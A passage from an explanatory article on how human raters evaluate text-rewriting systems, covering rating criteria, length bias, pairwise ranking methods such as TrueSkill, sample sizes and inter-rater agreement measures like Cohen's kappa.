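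Some of the mixed requests cause worse conflicts. One instruction is "Rewrite to haiku", and no haiku can keep the content of a whole paragraph. Another is to change a name throughout the text, so a correct output has to contradict its source. Raters can handle such cases sensibly if they first decide what the user wanted to keep, but then they are judging the instruction as well as the rewrite.

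### Shorter texts get lower ratings

Shortening creates a more systematic problem, because cutting words usually cuts content, so a system can get better ratings for meaning by cutting less. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) measured this effect in *Evaluating sentence compression*. They used a leading program of the time to cut 250 sentences to various lengths by deleting words, and asked judges to rate meaning and grammar from 1 to 5. Both ratings fell steadily as the sentences got shorter. To check whether the program was to blame, the researchers also cut 50 sentences by hand. Ratings of the hand-cut sentences fell less at first, but dropped sharply once less than about 40% of the original length remained.

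If one system keeps 65% of the words and another keeps 60%, the difference in length alone can shift the ratings by 0.1 points. Napoles and colleagues therefore repeated a published comparison in which a system by James Clarke and Mirella Lapata had beaten an earlier one by Ryan McDonald while producing longer sentences. They used 100 sentences and made both systems cut by the same amount.

| Test | System | Length kept | Meaning | Grammar |
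|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Clarke and Lapata | 78% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| As published | McDonald | 69% | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Equal lengths | Clarke and Lapata | 64% | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| Equal lengths | McDonald | 64% | 3.94 | 3.87 |

At equal lengths, McDonald's older system scored slightly higher. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the older system is better, but the newer system no longer has an advantage.

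The table also shows that ratings depend on the judges. McDonald's system scored 0.44 points higher for meaning and 0.70 higher for grammar in the new test, where different people rated its sentences. Both differences are larger than the gaps between the two systems in the published test. Ratings from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the scale and the lengths are the same. The layout of the task also affects ratings, since judges rated the grammar of the same sentences about 0.3 points lower when they saw the original alongside.

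Napoles and colleagues conclude that one system is better at shortening than another only if it gets higher ratings at the same length, or ratings at least as high with shorter output. The same problem affects summaries, and *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (2019) recommends adjusting human ratings for length too. But writers can shorten a text without losing content, for example by replacing "owing to the fact that" with "because". Toutanova, Brockett and colleagues, in *A Dataset and Evaluation Metrics for Abstractive Compression of Sentences* (2016), found that when people shorten texts, rephrasing preserves the meaning better than other changes do.

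Output length may also explain some of the differences in content preservation scores on OpenRewriteEval, including part of the best model's lead. Shu and colleagues report lengths for four of the five systems. Across the benchmark, outputs averaged 0.85 times the source length for Alpaca-PaLM 2, 0.92 for Alpaca 13B, 1.61 for Rewrite-PaLM 2 and 1.91 for its version with reinforcement learning. The four systems rank in the same order on content preservation. When asked to shorten a text, the model with reinforcement learning kept 94% of the length on average, while human writers kept 80% and Alpaca-PaLM 2 kept 45%. However, four systems are too few to establish a link, and human writers scored highest for content with texts only slightly longer than the originals.

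### Criteria for formality

Researchers who study formalising usually ask raters about style, meaning and fluency. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) covers 97 papers on changing the style of a text, such as its formality or sentiment, 69 of which used human ratings. Most had raters score each output by itself on a five-point scale. But the papers used many names for the criteria, and the names are not interchangeable. For example, raters may have judged "naturalness" in one paper and "grammaticality" in another, but "Gotta see both sides of the story" sounds natural and isn't standard grammar.

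*Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018), for example, uses three scales to rate sentences from Yahoo Answers. Formality runs from −3 (very informal) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (very formal), fluency from 1 to 5, and meaning from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely equivalent). Five crowd workers rated each of 500 sentences on every criterion. The table shows the average ratings for sentences about entertainment and music.

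| Version | Formality | Fluency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original informal sentence | −1.23 | 3.90 | |
| Human formal rewrite | 0.38 | 4.45 | 4.57 |
| Program with hand-written rules | −0.59 | 4.00 | 4.85 |
| Basic neural system | 0.05 | 4.05 | 3.55 |

The program with hand-written rules only makes changes such as capitalising names, expanding contractions and replacing slang. It scored higher than the human writers on preserving meaning because it changed so little, and a program that changed nothing would have scored even higher. The neural system made larger changes and lost much more of the meaning. Ratings for meaning are therefore hard to interpret without ratings for style. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, found similar trade-offs in three systems that changed the sentiment of reviews, and recommend comparing systems at specific points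 of the trade-off, for instance at the same strength of style.

One way to handle the trade-off is to require a rewrite to score well on every criterion. *Style Transfer as Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) counts an output as successful only if it scores 4 or 5 out of 5 on each of style, content and fluency. An unchanged copy fails, as does a formal sentence with a different meaning.

Rao and Tetreault asked human writers for formal sentences, but the results averaged only 0.38 for formality, closer to "neutral" than to "somewhat formal". The original sentences had averaged −1.23, and a remark about a pop singer can become much more formal without becoming formal in absolute terms. *Parallel Data Augmentation for Formality Style Transfer* (2020) therefore has raters score the improvement, with 2 for a significant one, 1 for a slight one and 0 for none. This is fairer to systems that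 start from very informal texts, but a system that correctly leaves an already formal sentence alone gets 0.

The same paper's raters gave 0 to any rewrite that omitted important details affecting the meaning, so "He is fond of the dogs" could get 0 there and 2 from the experts who rated OpenRewriteEval. Both scales run from 0 to 2, so a reader couldn't notice this difference from the average scores alone.

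### Criteria for simplification

For simplification, raters usually judge fluency, meaning and simplicity. In *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification*, Scialom, Martin and colleagues (2021) asked raters how fluent the text is, how well it expresses the original meaning and how much easier it is to read and understand. They also studied an existing set of ratings of system outputs that used the same three questions, and found that the scores tended to rise and fall together. The correlation, which is 1 for scores that move in perfect step and 0 for unrelated scores, was 0.86 between fluency and simplicity, 0.80 between fluency and meaning, and 0.67 between meaning and simplicity. A clumsy sentence may lead raters to lower all three scores, or systems that do badly on one criterion may do badly on the others too. When people rated simplifications by human writers, the correlations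 fell to 0.74, 0.53 and 0.37. So the criteria give more separate information when most of the texts are fluent.

Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, used scales from 1 to 3 and gave raters worked examples. In one, the original sentence reports that financial markets had expected Portugal to need help and that investors shrugged off the news. The simplification "Financial markets dismissed the news on Thursday" gets 3 for fluency, 1 for meaning and 3 for simplicity. Wu and Arase also told raters to choose 2 only when a decision was truly difficult, which makes each rating almost a yes-or-no question.

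Fluency was again close to the maximum, with averages between 2.97 and 3.00. Higher simplicity scores came with lower meaning scores. On sentences from news articles, an older system built for simplification scored 2.97 for simplicity but only 1.16 for meaning, because it often deleted long stretches of text. GPT-4 scored 2.82 for simplicity and 2.66 for meaning. Sentences simplified by professional editors scored 1.67 for meaning. The editors had been simplifying whole articles, so some of what they cut from one sentence may have appeared in another, where the raters couldn't see it.

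Wu and Arase also had raters mark errors of seven kinds, such as a changed meaning, an invented detail or a harder word than the original. GPT-4 made at least one error in 182 of 900 outputs. Its most common error was choosing a harder word, as when it changed "the only female entertainer allowed to perform" to "the sole woman performer permitted". From its simplicity ratings alone, between 2.69 and 2.82, a reader could infer that something was slightly wrong but not what. Marking errors takes a lot of time, however. The raters needed eight discussion sessions of about three hours each to settle their disagreements.

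### Would you use it?

In the studies above, raters judge aspects of quality separately, and others have to combine the judgements. *WRAVAL* (Benedict, Butler and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on a language model as judge, but its human raters answered a single question about whether they could use the rewrite. The possible answers were "This is not a rewrite" (0), "I can't use this rewrite" (1), "I would use this rewrite with minor changes" (2) and "I can use this rewrite as is" (3).

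The lowest answer covers cases where a chatbot replies to a message instead of rewriting it, which most other scales leave out. If someone asks for a more formal version of "Could we do Friday instead?" and gets "Friday works for me!", the output is fluent and coherent but useless.

A practical question also works better when a rewrite has a single serious mistake. Suppose a formal version of the message to Sam proposes Saturday instead of Friday. Under the OpenRewriteEval guide, it could get 1 for factuality and 2 for everything else, for an average of 1.8, about the same as ChatGPT's. A rater who has to decide whether to send the message can't ignore the wrong day. But developers can't tell from a readiness score of 1 whether the problem was the wrong day, a stiff tone or bad grammar. The raters also had to imagine being the sender, since they were colleagues of the researchers and a language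 model had written the messages.

### Who should rate

The choice of raters should depend on the question. Briakou and colleagues found that 38% of the human evaluations in their review used crowd workers, and in 45% it was unclear who the raters were. Less than a third of those with crowd workers included any quality control. *Semi-supervised Formality Style Transfer using Language Model Discriminator and Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), which reuses Rao and Tetreault's scales, was more careful and accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. These requirements help exclude careless workers, but they don't test whether someone notices that "I think that" and "It is believed that" mean different things.

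Experts, too, can differ in how they judge meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers in language technology compared scientific claims with rewrites and judged whether the meaning was the same, yes or no. One found a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They didn't all rate the same claims, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. How reliable a system looks can therefore depend on which expert rates it.

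For simplification, the natural raters are the people the simplified text is meant for. Wu and Arase chose advanced learners of English because they would notice difficult words that native speakers overlook. But these raters were graduate students, and text they find easy might still be hard for a beginner or someone with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

None of these studies asked the person who wrote the source text to judge the rewrite, though that person often knows things other raters can't and is the only reliable judge of invented personal details. For example, only the sender of the message to Sam knows whether one son is ill or several, and whether an elaboration that mentions staying home to look after him is true.

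But asking authors only whether they are happy with a rewrite can miss a loss of voice. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays with or without access to a language model and then rated their own work. Those who relied heavily on the model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

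Other readers can judge voice to some extent. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tests ways of rewriting students' posts so that their writers are harder to identify. Raters saw an original post with two rewrites and chose the one that sounded more like the same person, or called them equal. Placeholders such as "[Your Name]" could have given some rewrites away, so the researchers checked that their result held without those items. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare texts for clarity, trustworthiness, excitement and authenticity, which includes whether the author seems genuine. A stranger can say whether a text sounds like a real person, but raters who see only one post can't know how its writer usually writes.

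## From single judgments to a ranking of systems

A rater judges one output at a time or compares a few side by side. To find out which system is best, researchers have to combine hundreds or thousands of these judgments into one score per system, and the method they choose can change which system ranks first.

### Averaging ratings

The simplest method is to have raters mark each output on a short scale and average the marks, as Shu and colleagues did with their scales from 0 to 2. The averages are easy to check, and a separate average for each criterion shows where a system is weak. But raters using a short scale can't record small differences, such as when two outputs both deserve full marks but one is slightly better.

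Raters use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways. Suppose a strict rater's marks average 60 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the marks spread) of 10, while a generous rater's marks average 85 with a standard deviation of 5. A mark of 75 is a high mark from the strict rater but a low one from the generous rater. Researchers correct for this by standardising, which means subtracting the rater's average from each mark and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. The strict rater's 75 becomes +1.5 and the generous rater's 75 becomes −2.

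Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *LENS*, standardised the marks in SimpEval, their collection of human ratings of simplified sentences. One part covers 100 Wikipedia sentences, each in 24 versions: 18 by automatic systems, four by people, one scrambled and one left unchanged. Standardising swapped the ranks of a few neighbouring systems. For example, ControlT5 led MUSS by 84.70 to 84.48 on the raw marks, but trailed it by 0.650 to 0.653 afterwards. Every swap involved systems whose raw averages were within half a point of each other, so a cautious reader would already have treated them as tied.

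Standardising matters more when raters see different outputs, but it then assumes that each rater's share was about equally good. If one rater happened to get most of the bad outputs, subtracting that rater's low average would hide how bad those outputs were.

The unchanged sentences averaged 76.81, a higher score than 10 of the 18 systems received. Raters gave one mark for overall quality, and an unchanged Wikipedia sentence is usually good English that keeps all its meaning, even though it hasn't been simplified.

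### Ranking, then rating

Raters who see outputs one at a time have to remember what kind of output they scored 80 an hour ago. For SimpEval, Maddela and colleagues had raters look at all the versions of a sentence together, sometimes more than 20. A program first sorted the versions by whether they mainly split the sentence, deleted parts of it or paraphrased it. It also highlighted the edits, and the raters corrected its mistakes. They then moved the versions up and down the screen until similar ones were next to each other, and scored each from 0 to 100.

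To see whether this changed the results, the researchers also collected ratings of the same outputs for fluency, meaning and simplicity, once on five-point scales and once on scales from 0 to 100. The outputs came from 60 long Wikipedia sentences about recent events. All the systems date from 2022 or earlier.

| Writer | Five-point scales, average | 0–100 scales, average | Ranked, then rated |
|---|---|---|---|
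| Human writer 1 | 3.50 | 88.30 | 81.57 |
| Human writer 2 | 3.53 | 88.53 | 81.87 |
| GPT-3.5, given five examples | 3.48 | 88.62 | 79.59 |
| GPT-3.5, given none | 3.37 | 85.21 | 75.27 |
| MUSS | 3.12 | 80.56 | 70.74 |
| T5-3B | 3.19 | 79.21 | 64.98 |

All three methods put the human writers and GPT-3.5 above the two older systems, but they disagree about close competitors. GPT-3.5 with five examples narrowly comes first in one column and is third in the others. T5-3B beats MUSS on the five-point scales but loses to it by almost six points when raters rank the outputs before scoring them. T5-3B wrote fluent sentences and kept much of the meaning but hardly simplified anything. Averaging the three criteria equally lets its fluency and preservation of meaning offset that weakness, while raters who gave one overall score apparently penalised it more.

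Side-by-side rating makes marks from different sessions harder to compare, because a mark may depend on the other outputs shown. An average simplification could look good among poor ones.

### From pairwise judgments to scores

Raters can choose the better of two outputs, or call them equal, instead of giving each a numerical score. Raters can make these pairwise judgments faster by putting several outputs in order, because an order of five contains ten pairs.

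Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015), in *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, used this approach for the first large human evaluation of proofreading systems. They compared the outputs of 12 systems from the 2014 competition, with the unchanged source text as a thirteenth. Eight native speakers with a background in linguistics ranked up to five different corrections of a sentence from best to worst. These judges saw the sentences before and after the one being corrected but no reference rewrite, and they decided for themselves what "better" meant. On average, the 13 versions of a sentence included only 5.7 distinct ones, so the researchers showed identical corrections once and counted the result for every system that had produced them.

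#### Expected Wins

The researchers then needed a score for each system. One method, Expected Wins, estimates how likely a system is to beat a randomly chosen opponent. For each opponent, it divides the system's wins by its wins plus losses, ignoring ties, then averages these shares over all opponents. In this invented example, raters have compared three systems in pairs, 40 times per pair.

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Expected Wins |
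|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 12 of 20 = 0.60 | 27 of 30 = 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 8 of 20 = 0.40 | | 14 of 20 = 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C | 3 of 30 = 0.10 | 6 of 20 = 0.30 | | 0.20 |

The missing comparisons are ties, with 20 between A and B, ten between A and C, and 20 between B and C. Ignoring ties can mislead. If raters had called A and B equal 38 times and preferred A twice, A's share against B would be 2 of 2, or 1.00. A's score would rise to 0.95 and B's would fall to 0.35, although raters could hardly tell the two apart.

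The score also depends on the opponents. Suppose a fourth system is added that loses to B 95% of the time. B's score rises from 0.55 to 0.68, though B hasn't changed. Expected Wins scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

#### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, accounts for both ties and the strength of opponents. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) adapted it to translation systems in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. It keeps an estimate of each system's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Each pairwise judgment raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. If a system with a high estimate beats one with a low estimate, almost nothing changes, but an upset moves both estimates a lot. A tie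 between a strong and a weak system is also surprising, so it moves their estimates closer together. Estimates change most at the beginning, when they are most uncertain, and less as judgments accumulate.

The uncertainty also helps researchers choose which systems to compare next. Repeatedly comparing the best system with the worst adds little information, so TrueSkill can select pairs that look evenly matched. In one French-to-English translation contest, 25,000 judgments were enough for it to sort 13 systems into distinct groups, whereas the organisers had used 80,000.

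On the proofreading judgments, TrueSkill had no such advantage. Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested how well each method predicted judgments left out of its calculation. Excluding ties, Expected Wins got 58.18% right and TrueSkill 58.15%. Both methods ranked AMU, the system from a Polish university, first. Expected Wins put RAC second and the Cambridge system third, and TrueSkill swapped them.

The researchers used bootstrapping to find out which differences were reliable. They drew judgments at random from their collection, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems using that sample. They did this 1,000 times, then discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks to get its range. With Expected Wins, RAC ranged from second to third and the Cambridge system from second to fourth, so their order could easily be due to chance.

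Today's chatbot leaderboards mostly use a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) explains. This method gives each system a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. Two systems of equal strength each win 50% of the time, and a system whose strength is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. The scores are still relative. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks models by having them debate, reports that adding one new model moved another model's Bradley–Terry score from 1963 to 1981. The debate ranking uses TrueSkill instead because its scores moved less.

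#### What counting wins leaves out

All these methods record which output was better but not by how much. Suppose one system rewrites 100 messages slightly better than its rival in 95 cases, but changes the day of a meeting in the other five. It would lead any ranking based on wins. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, raters might give it two points more than its rival for each small improvement and 60 fewer for each wrong day, so its average would be 1.1 points lower. Someone who sends the messages without checking them would probably prefer the rival. Pairwise judgments suit tasks in which most outputs are acceptable and the differences are small, but they can hide rare, serious mistakes.

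Human rankings of proofreading systems come from counting wins in pairwise comparisons, whereas rankings by automatic metrics usually come from averaging scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) converted the metrics' scores into pairwise comparisons and ran TrueSkill on them. This brought most metrics' rankings closer to the human ones.

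### SEEDA: judging edits and judging sentences

For proofreading, raters can also judge each edit separately. This gives more detailed feedback, but a sentence full of good edits may not be a good sentence. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* by having the same people judge the same corrections edit by edit and as whole sentences, which produced a collection called SEEDA.

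The source texts are the learner essays from the 2014 competition. Each sentence has 15 versions. Eleven come from neural systems built for proofreading, and one comes from GPT-3.5, which first saw two sample corrections. Experts wrote two more, one with minimal edits and one with fluency edits, and the last is the unchanged source sentence. Three native English speakers each worked through 200 sets of up to five versions. The researchers favoured sentences that the systems had corrected in many different ways. This saves effort but probably makes the systems look more different than a user would find them.

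In the edit-by-edit task, raters first marked the errors in the source sentence, using a list of 25 error types. A program extracted the edits from each correction, and the raters decided whether each edit was an improvement and whether it fixed an error they had marked. The researchers used these answers to calculate precision, recall and F0.5 for each correction, and ranked the corrections by F0.5. In the whole-sentence task, the raters ranked the corrections themselves, by their own judgment of which were better. They saw the surrounding sentences in both tasks.

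#### A tie on edits, first and last as sentences

One learner's sentence about a hereditary disease began "Do one who suffered from this disease keep it a secret" and ended "of infrom their relatives?" The table shows what two of the corrections changed.

| Source text | "Should" version | "Does" version |
|---|---|---|
| Do | Should | Does |
| one | someone | someone |
| suffered | suffered | suffers |
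| of infrom | or inform | from |

When the raters judged edits, the two versions tied for first place. Each change in the "does" version is defensible. "Does" agrees with "someone", "suffers" fits the present tense, and "of infrom" could well be a botched "from". If a rater accepts all the edits and they cover all the errors, precision and recall are both 1, so F0.5 is 1 too.

When the raters judged whole sentences, they ranked the "should" version first and the "does" version fifth and last. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a correction can consist entirely of valid edits and still read unnaturally in context. The problem seems to be meaning more than fluency. The "does" version asks whether people with the disease hide it from their relatives. The learner was asking whether they should, because the next sentence calls regular health checks "also" a duty, which makes sense only if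 the writer has just raised another duty. The "does" version also drops the choice between secrecy and telling the family. An editor who checks each change separately can miss these problems, because no single change is wrong.

A rater's edit-based and sentence-based judgments of the same pair often differed, with an agreement coefficient of only 0.36. Raters also called more pairs equal when judging edits (27%) than when judging sentences (15%). But many of the differences cancelled out across sentences, so the two rankings of systems were similar.

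#### The rankings

The table shows the TrueSkill scores for some of the 15 versions and the range of ranks each could plausibly have. The scores have no fixed unit, so only the gaps within a column matter.

| Version | Sentence score | Ranks | Edit score | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, fluency edits | 0.992 | 1 | 0.679 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.743 | 2 | 0.583 | 2 |
| T5 | 0.179 | 3–4 | 0.097 | 4–6 |
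| TransGEC | 0.175 | 3–4 | 0.173 | 3 |
| Human, minimal edits | 0.067 | 5–6 | 0.078 | 4–7 |
| TemplateGEC | −0.168 | 9–12 | −0.211 | 13–14 |
| BART | −0.300 | 14 | −0.231 | 13–14 |
| Unchanged source text | −0.992 | 15 | −0.797 | 15 |

The fluent human version ranked first and GPT-3.5 second, whichever way people judged. Both were far ahead of the minimal human correction, which several specialised systems also matched or beat. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest from this that such systems might surpass people at correcting text.

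The ranking shows that readers prefer fluent rewrites of learners' sentences, but not that GPT-3.5 was better at correcting errors and leaving the rest alone. The minimal-edit version lost partly because the experts had to leave awkward but correct wording alone, while the raters could reward anything that read better. When the same experts worked under a looser instruction, they produced the top-ranked version, ahead of GPT-3.5.

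The version of GPT-3.5 tested dates from 2022, but later work points in the same direction. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), about 74% of a specially trained GPT-4o's corrections that differed from the reference were judged equally good or better. Two language models did most of the judging, and people decided only the cases on which the models disagreed. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) still used SEEDA to test a new metric in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, so a metric can do well today by agreeing with people about systems from 2023 or earlier.

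### How many items are enough

Any ranking based on a sample depends partly on chance. If a system wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95 samples out of 100 will give a result within that distance of the true share. The table gives the margin for three study sizes: the 80 items that experts rated for Shu and colleagues, the 200 sets that each SEEDA rater judged, and the roughly 1,000 items in a study from Microsoft.

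| Items | Margin if the true share is 50% | Margin if it is 22% | Likely results if it is 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±11.0 points | ±9.1 points | 13% to 31% |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±5.7 points | 16% to 28% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.6 points | 19% to 25% |

Researchers need four times as many items to halve the margin of error. If a system wins 52% of its comparisons, they need about 2,400 comparisons to shrink the margin to two points and distinguish the result from a 50% win rate.

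For the Microsoft study *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to reword short texts from presentation slides. They compared its rewrites with those of the much larger GPT-5-Chat, which also acted as the judge. Before the training, the small model won 22.34% of the comparisons on the final set of about 1,000 texts. On other samples its win rate was often only 12% to 13%.

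Chance alone could produce such a gap, but only in small samples. If the true rate is 22%, about 10% of 40-text samples would give a rate of 12.5% or less, compared with only 2–3% of 80-text samples. Since the low results came up often, the samples probably also differed in content. Tadimeti and colleagues noticed that very short texts are prone to substitutions that narrow the meaning, so a sample with many of them could be harder for a small model. They built their final set with a fixed mix of lengths.

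After the training, the small model's win rate was 29.66%, a gain of about seven points. With 1,000 texts, the margin of error for the difference between two such rates is about four points, so the gain is probably real. With 200 texts, the margin would have been almost nine points, and the same gain could have been luck. Early experiments with smaller training sets and fewer test texts often suggested bigger gains, as one would expect if researchers notice their luckiest results first.

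Some researchers report this uncertainty. *METC* (2026), which tests programs that label the type of each correction, had professional annotators check 200 English items per system. The likely ranges for two systems overlapped, and the paper reports them as comparable.

#### Pairs and raters are not independent

A large number of pairwise judgments can give a false sense of precision. SEEDA's 5,347 judgments come from only 600 orderings, so a rater who misunderstands one source sentence can get up to ten judgments wrong. The bootstrap that Grundkiewicz and colleagues used resamples individual judgments as if they were independent, so its ranges are likely to be too narrow.

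A reliable ranking also needs enough raters. In the 2015 evaluation, one judge ranked the Cambridge system first and another ranked it eleventh out of 13, although each had ordered 400 sets. Three judges, as in SEEDA, may share a taste that most readers don't. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, found that a ranking of five systems needed about 200 raters to become stable, and a ranking of seven about 100. Listeners' tastes in voices may vary more than readers' views on grammar, so rankings of proofreading systems may need fewer raters.

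More raters per item also help. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few to test reliably whether one system beats another. SimpEval has three to five ratings per output, which is more than most rewriting studies collect.

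## How far raters agree

If a different group of raters would reverse a ranking of two systems, the ranking reflects the raters' tastes more than the systems' quality. Researchers check for this by having several raters judge the same outputs and measuring how often they agree. Published agreement coefficients for rewriting range from below 0.1 to above 0.9, and much of that variation comes from the choice of outputs and formula rather than from the raters.

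### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. But raters often agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to label outputs good or bad will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa (κ), the most common agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of outputs on which the raters agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did.

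Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs. Both call 90 of them good, and each calls a different five bad.

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: bad | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 outputs. But each of them says "good" 95% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the outputs. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The raters did not agree on a single bad output. If they had both called 45 outputs good, both called 45 bad and split on the other ten, they would also have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

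Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and different people may rate different items, because it estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. In their basic forms, Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa ignore the size of a disagreement, so on a scale from 0 to 2, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 0 and 2. Krippendorff's alpha can take size into account. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it can measure disagreement by the squared difference, so that marks of 20 and 80 count 36 times as much as marks of 70 and 80. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the texts, rather than from differences between raters or random noise.

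All of these coefficients fall when the outputs are nearly all alike. Gwet's AC1 avoids this by using an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one label becomes dominant. In the example above, AC1 is about 0.89. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. AC1 is a fair guide to how often a second rater would repeat the first rater's label, and kappa shows whether the raters can pick out the same bad outputs. For a benchmark meant to find bad rewrites, agreement on the bad outputs is usually more important.

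### Agreement at the top of the scale

Five language experts rated OpenRewriteEval outputs from 0 to 2. Shu and colleagues report Fleiss' kappas of 0.78 for both instruction success and content preservation, 0.77 for factuality, 0.93 for coherence and 0.80 for fluency, which they take as evidence that the ratings are reliable. Yet nearly all the coherence and fluency ratings were 2s, and kappa tends to fall sharply when most ratings are the same, even if raters agree.

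The kappa of 0.93 for coherence implies that the experts took points off almost exactly the same few rewrites. If each of the five experts rated the 80 rewrites by all six writers, they gave 2,400 marks for coherence, and the published averages imply that they withheld only about 40 points in total. Had those lost points been scattered at random over the 480 rewrites, any two experts would still have agreed on about 97% of the rewrites, but kappa would have been about 0. A kappa of 0.93 requires agreement on 99.8%, which means that all five experts marked down the same seven or eight rewrites and one expert differed from the others on two or three more.

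That is possible if the few incoherent rewrites were glaringly bad. The generous top mark also helps by keeping borderline cases from producing disagreement. Still, the figure depends on about ten rewrites out of 480, and each further rewrite on which one expert dissented would have lowered it by about 0.02. The 0.78 for instruction success has a firmer basis, since the experts withheld about a fifth of the available points. Even if the experts agreed perfectly that almost every rewrite deserves a 2, their scores would not help anyone choose between the systems.

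Wu and Arase met the same problem with simplified sentences. Their three raters' marks for fluency overlapped in 97% to nearly 100% of cases. They tried Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC, but all three gave degenerate values because the raters agreed too much, so they reported the overlap instead. But overlap is high whenever most outputs get the same mark. For meaning, the raters overlapped on 87% of an older system's simplified news sentences, where the average mark was 1.16 out of 3, and on only 58% of its simplified Wikipedia sentences, where the average was 2.43. Overlap was higher on the news sentences because almost all of them deserved a 1, not because the raters were more careful.

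### Ranking corrected sentences

For proofreading, the best-documented agreement figures come from SEEDA and the 2015 study it updates. Both measured agreement between raters on pairwise judgments (better, worse or equal) and repeated some sets to check whether raters agreed with their own earlier judgments.

| Study and task | Kappa between raters | Kappa for a rater against themselves |
|---|---|---|
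| Grundkiewicz and colleagues, whole sentences | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, whole sentences | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, edits | 0.28 | 0.61 |

A kappa of 0.41 means that two SEEDA raters reached the same verdict on roughly 63% of pairs, compared with about 38% expected by chance given how often the raters used each answer. The kappa of 0.29 from 2015 means that raters agreed on a little over half of pairs.

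Verbal labels for such figures don't help much. Grundkiewicz and colleagues call their 0.29 "weak", while Kobayashi and colleagues call their 0.28 "fair".

In the 2015 results, kappa between two judges ranged from 0.10 to 0.46. One judge agreed slightly less with their own earlier rankings (0.34) than with those of two colleagues (0.35 and 0.37). Agreement was low partly because the judges never saw two identical corrections in the same set, which removed the easiest ties. They also differed in how often they called two outputs equal, from 15% of pairs for one judge to 41% for another. In SEEDA, the range for whole sentences was 2% to 29%. If the raters at the two ends had judged the same pairs, they would have disagreed on at least a quarter of them because one would have called a tie and the other would not.

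Despite all this, the rankings of systems were fairly stable. In 2015, six of the eight judges put the same system, AMU, in first place. In SEEDA, rankings based on edits and on whole sentences agreed at 0.83, although the pairwise judgments behind them agreed at only 0.36. Disagreements about single sentences partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences, provided the raters don't all lean the same way. So a kappa of 0.4 may be good enough for ranking clearly different systems, but it is a poor basis for treating the verdict on any one sentence as the truth.

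### Simplification

In SimpEval, the collection of ratings from 0 to 100 for simplified sentences, agreement fell as systems improved. Maddela and colleagues report an alpha of 0.70 for the part that covers older systems and 0.32 for the part that includes GPT-3.5. They attribute some of the drop to GPT-3.5, whose outputs were almost as good as those written by people.

The spread of quality supports this. Average scores ran from 35 for a scrambled sentence to 87 for a human rewrite in the older part, but only from 65 to 82 in the newer part. As an invented example, suppose raters' marks for any text vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the texts' true quality has a standard deviation of 23 points, the ICC is 23² / (23² + 15²), or 0.70. If that standard deviation falls to 10, the ICC is 10² / (10² + 15²), or 0.31. The drop could therefore happen even if the raters were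 exactly as careful as before. However, the newer sentences were also about twice as long, and three people rated each output instead of five.

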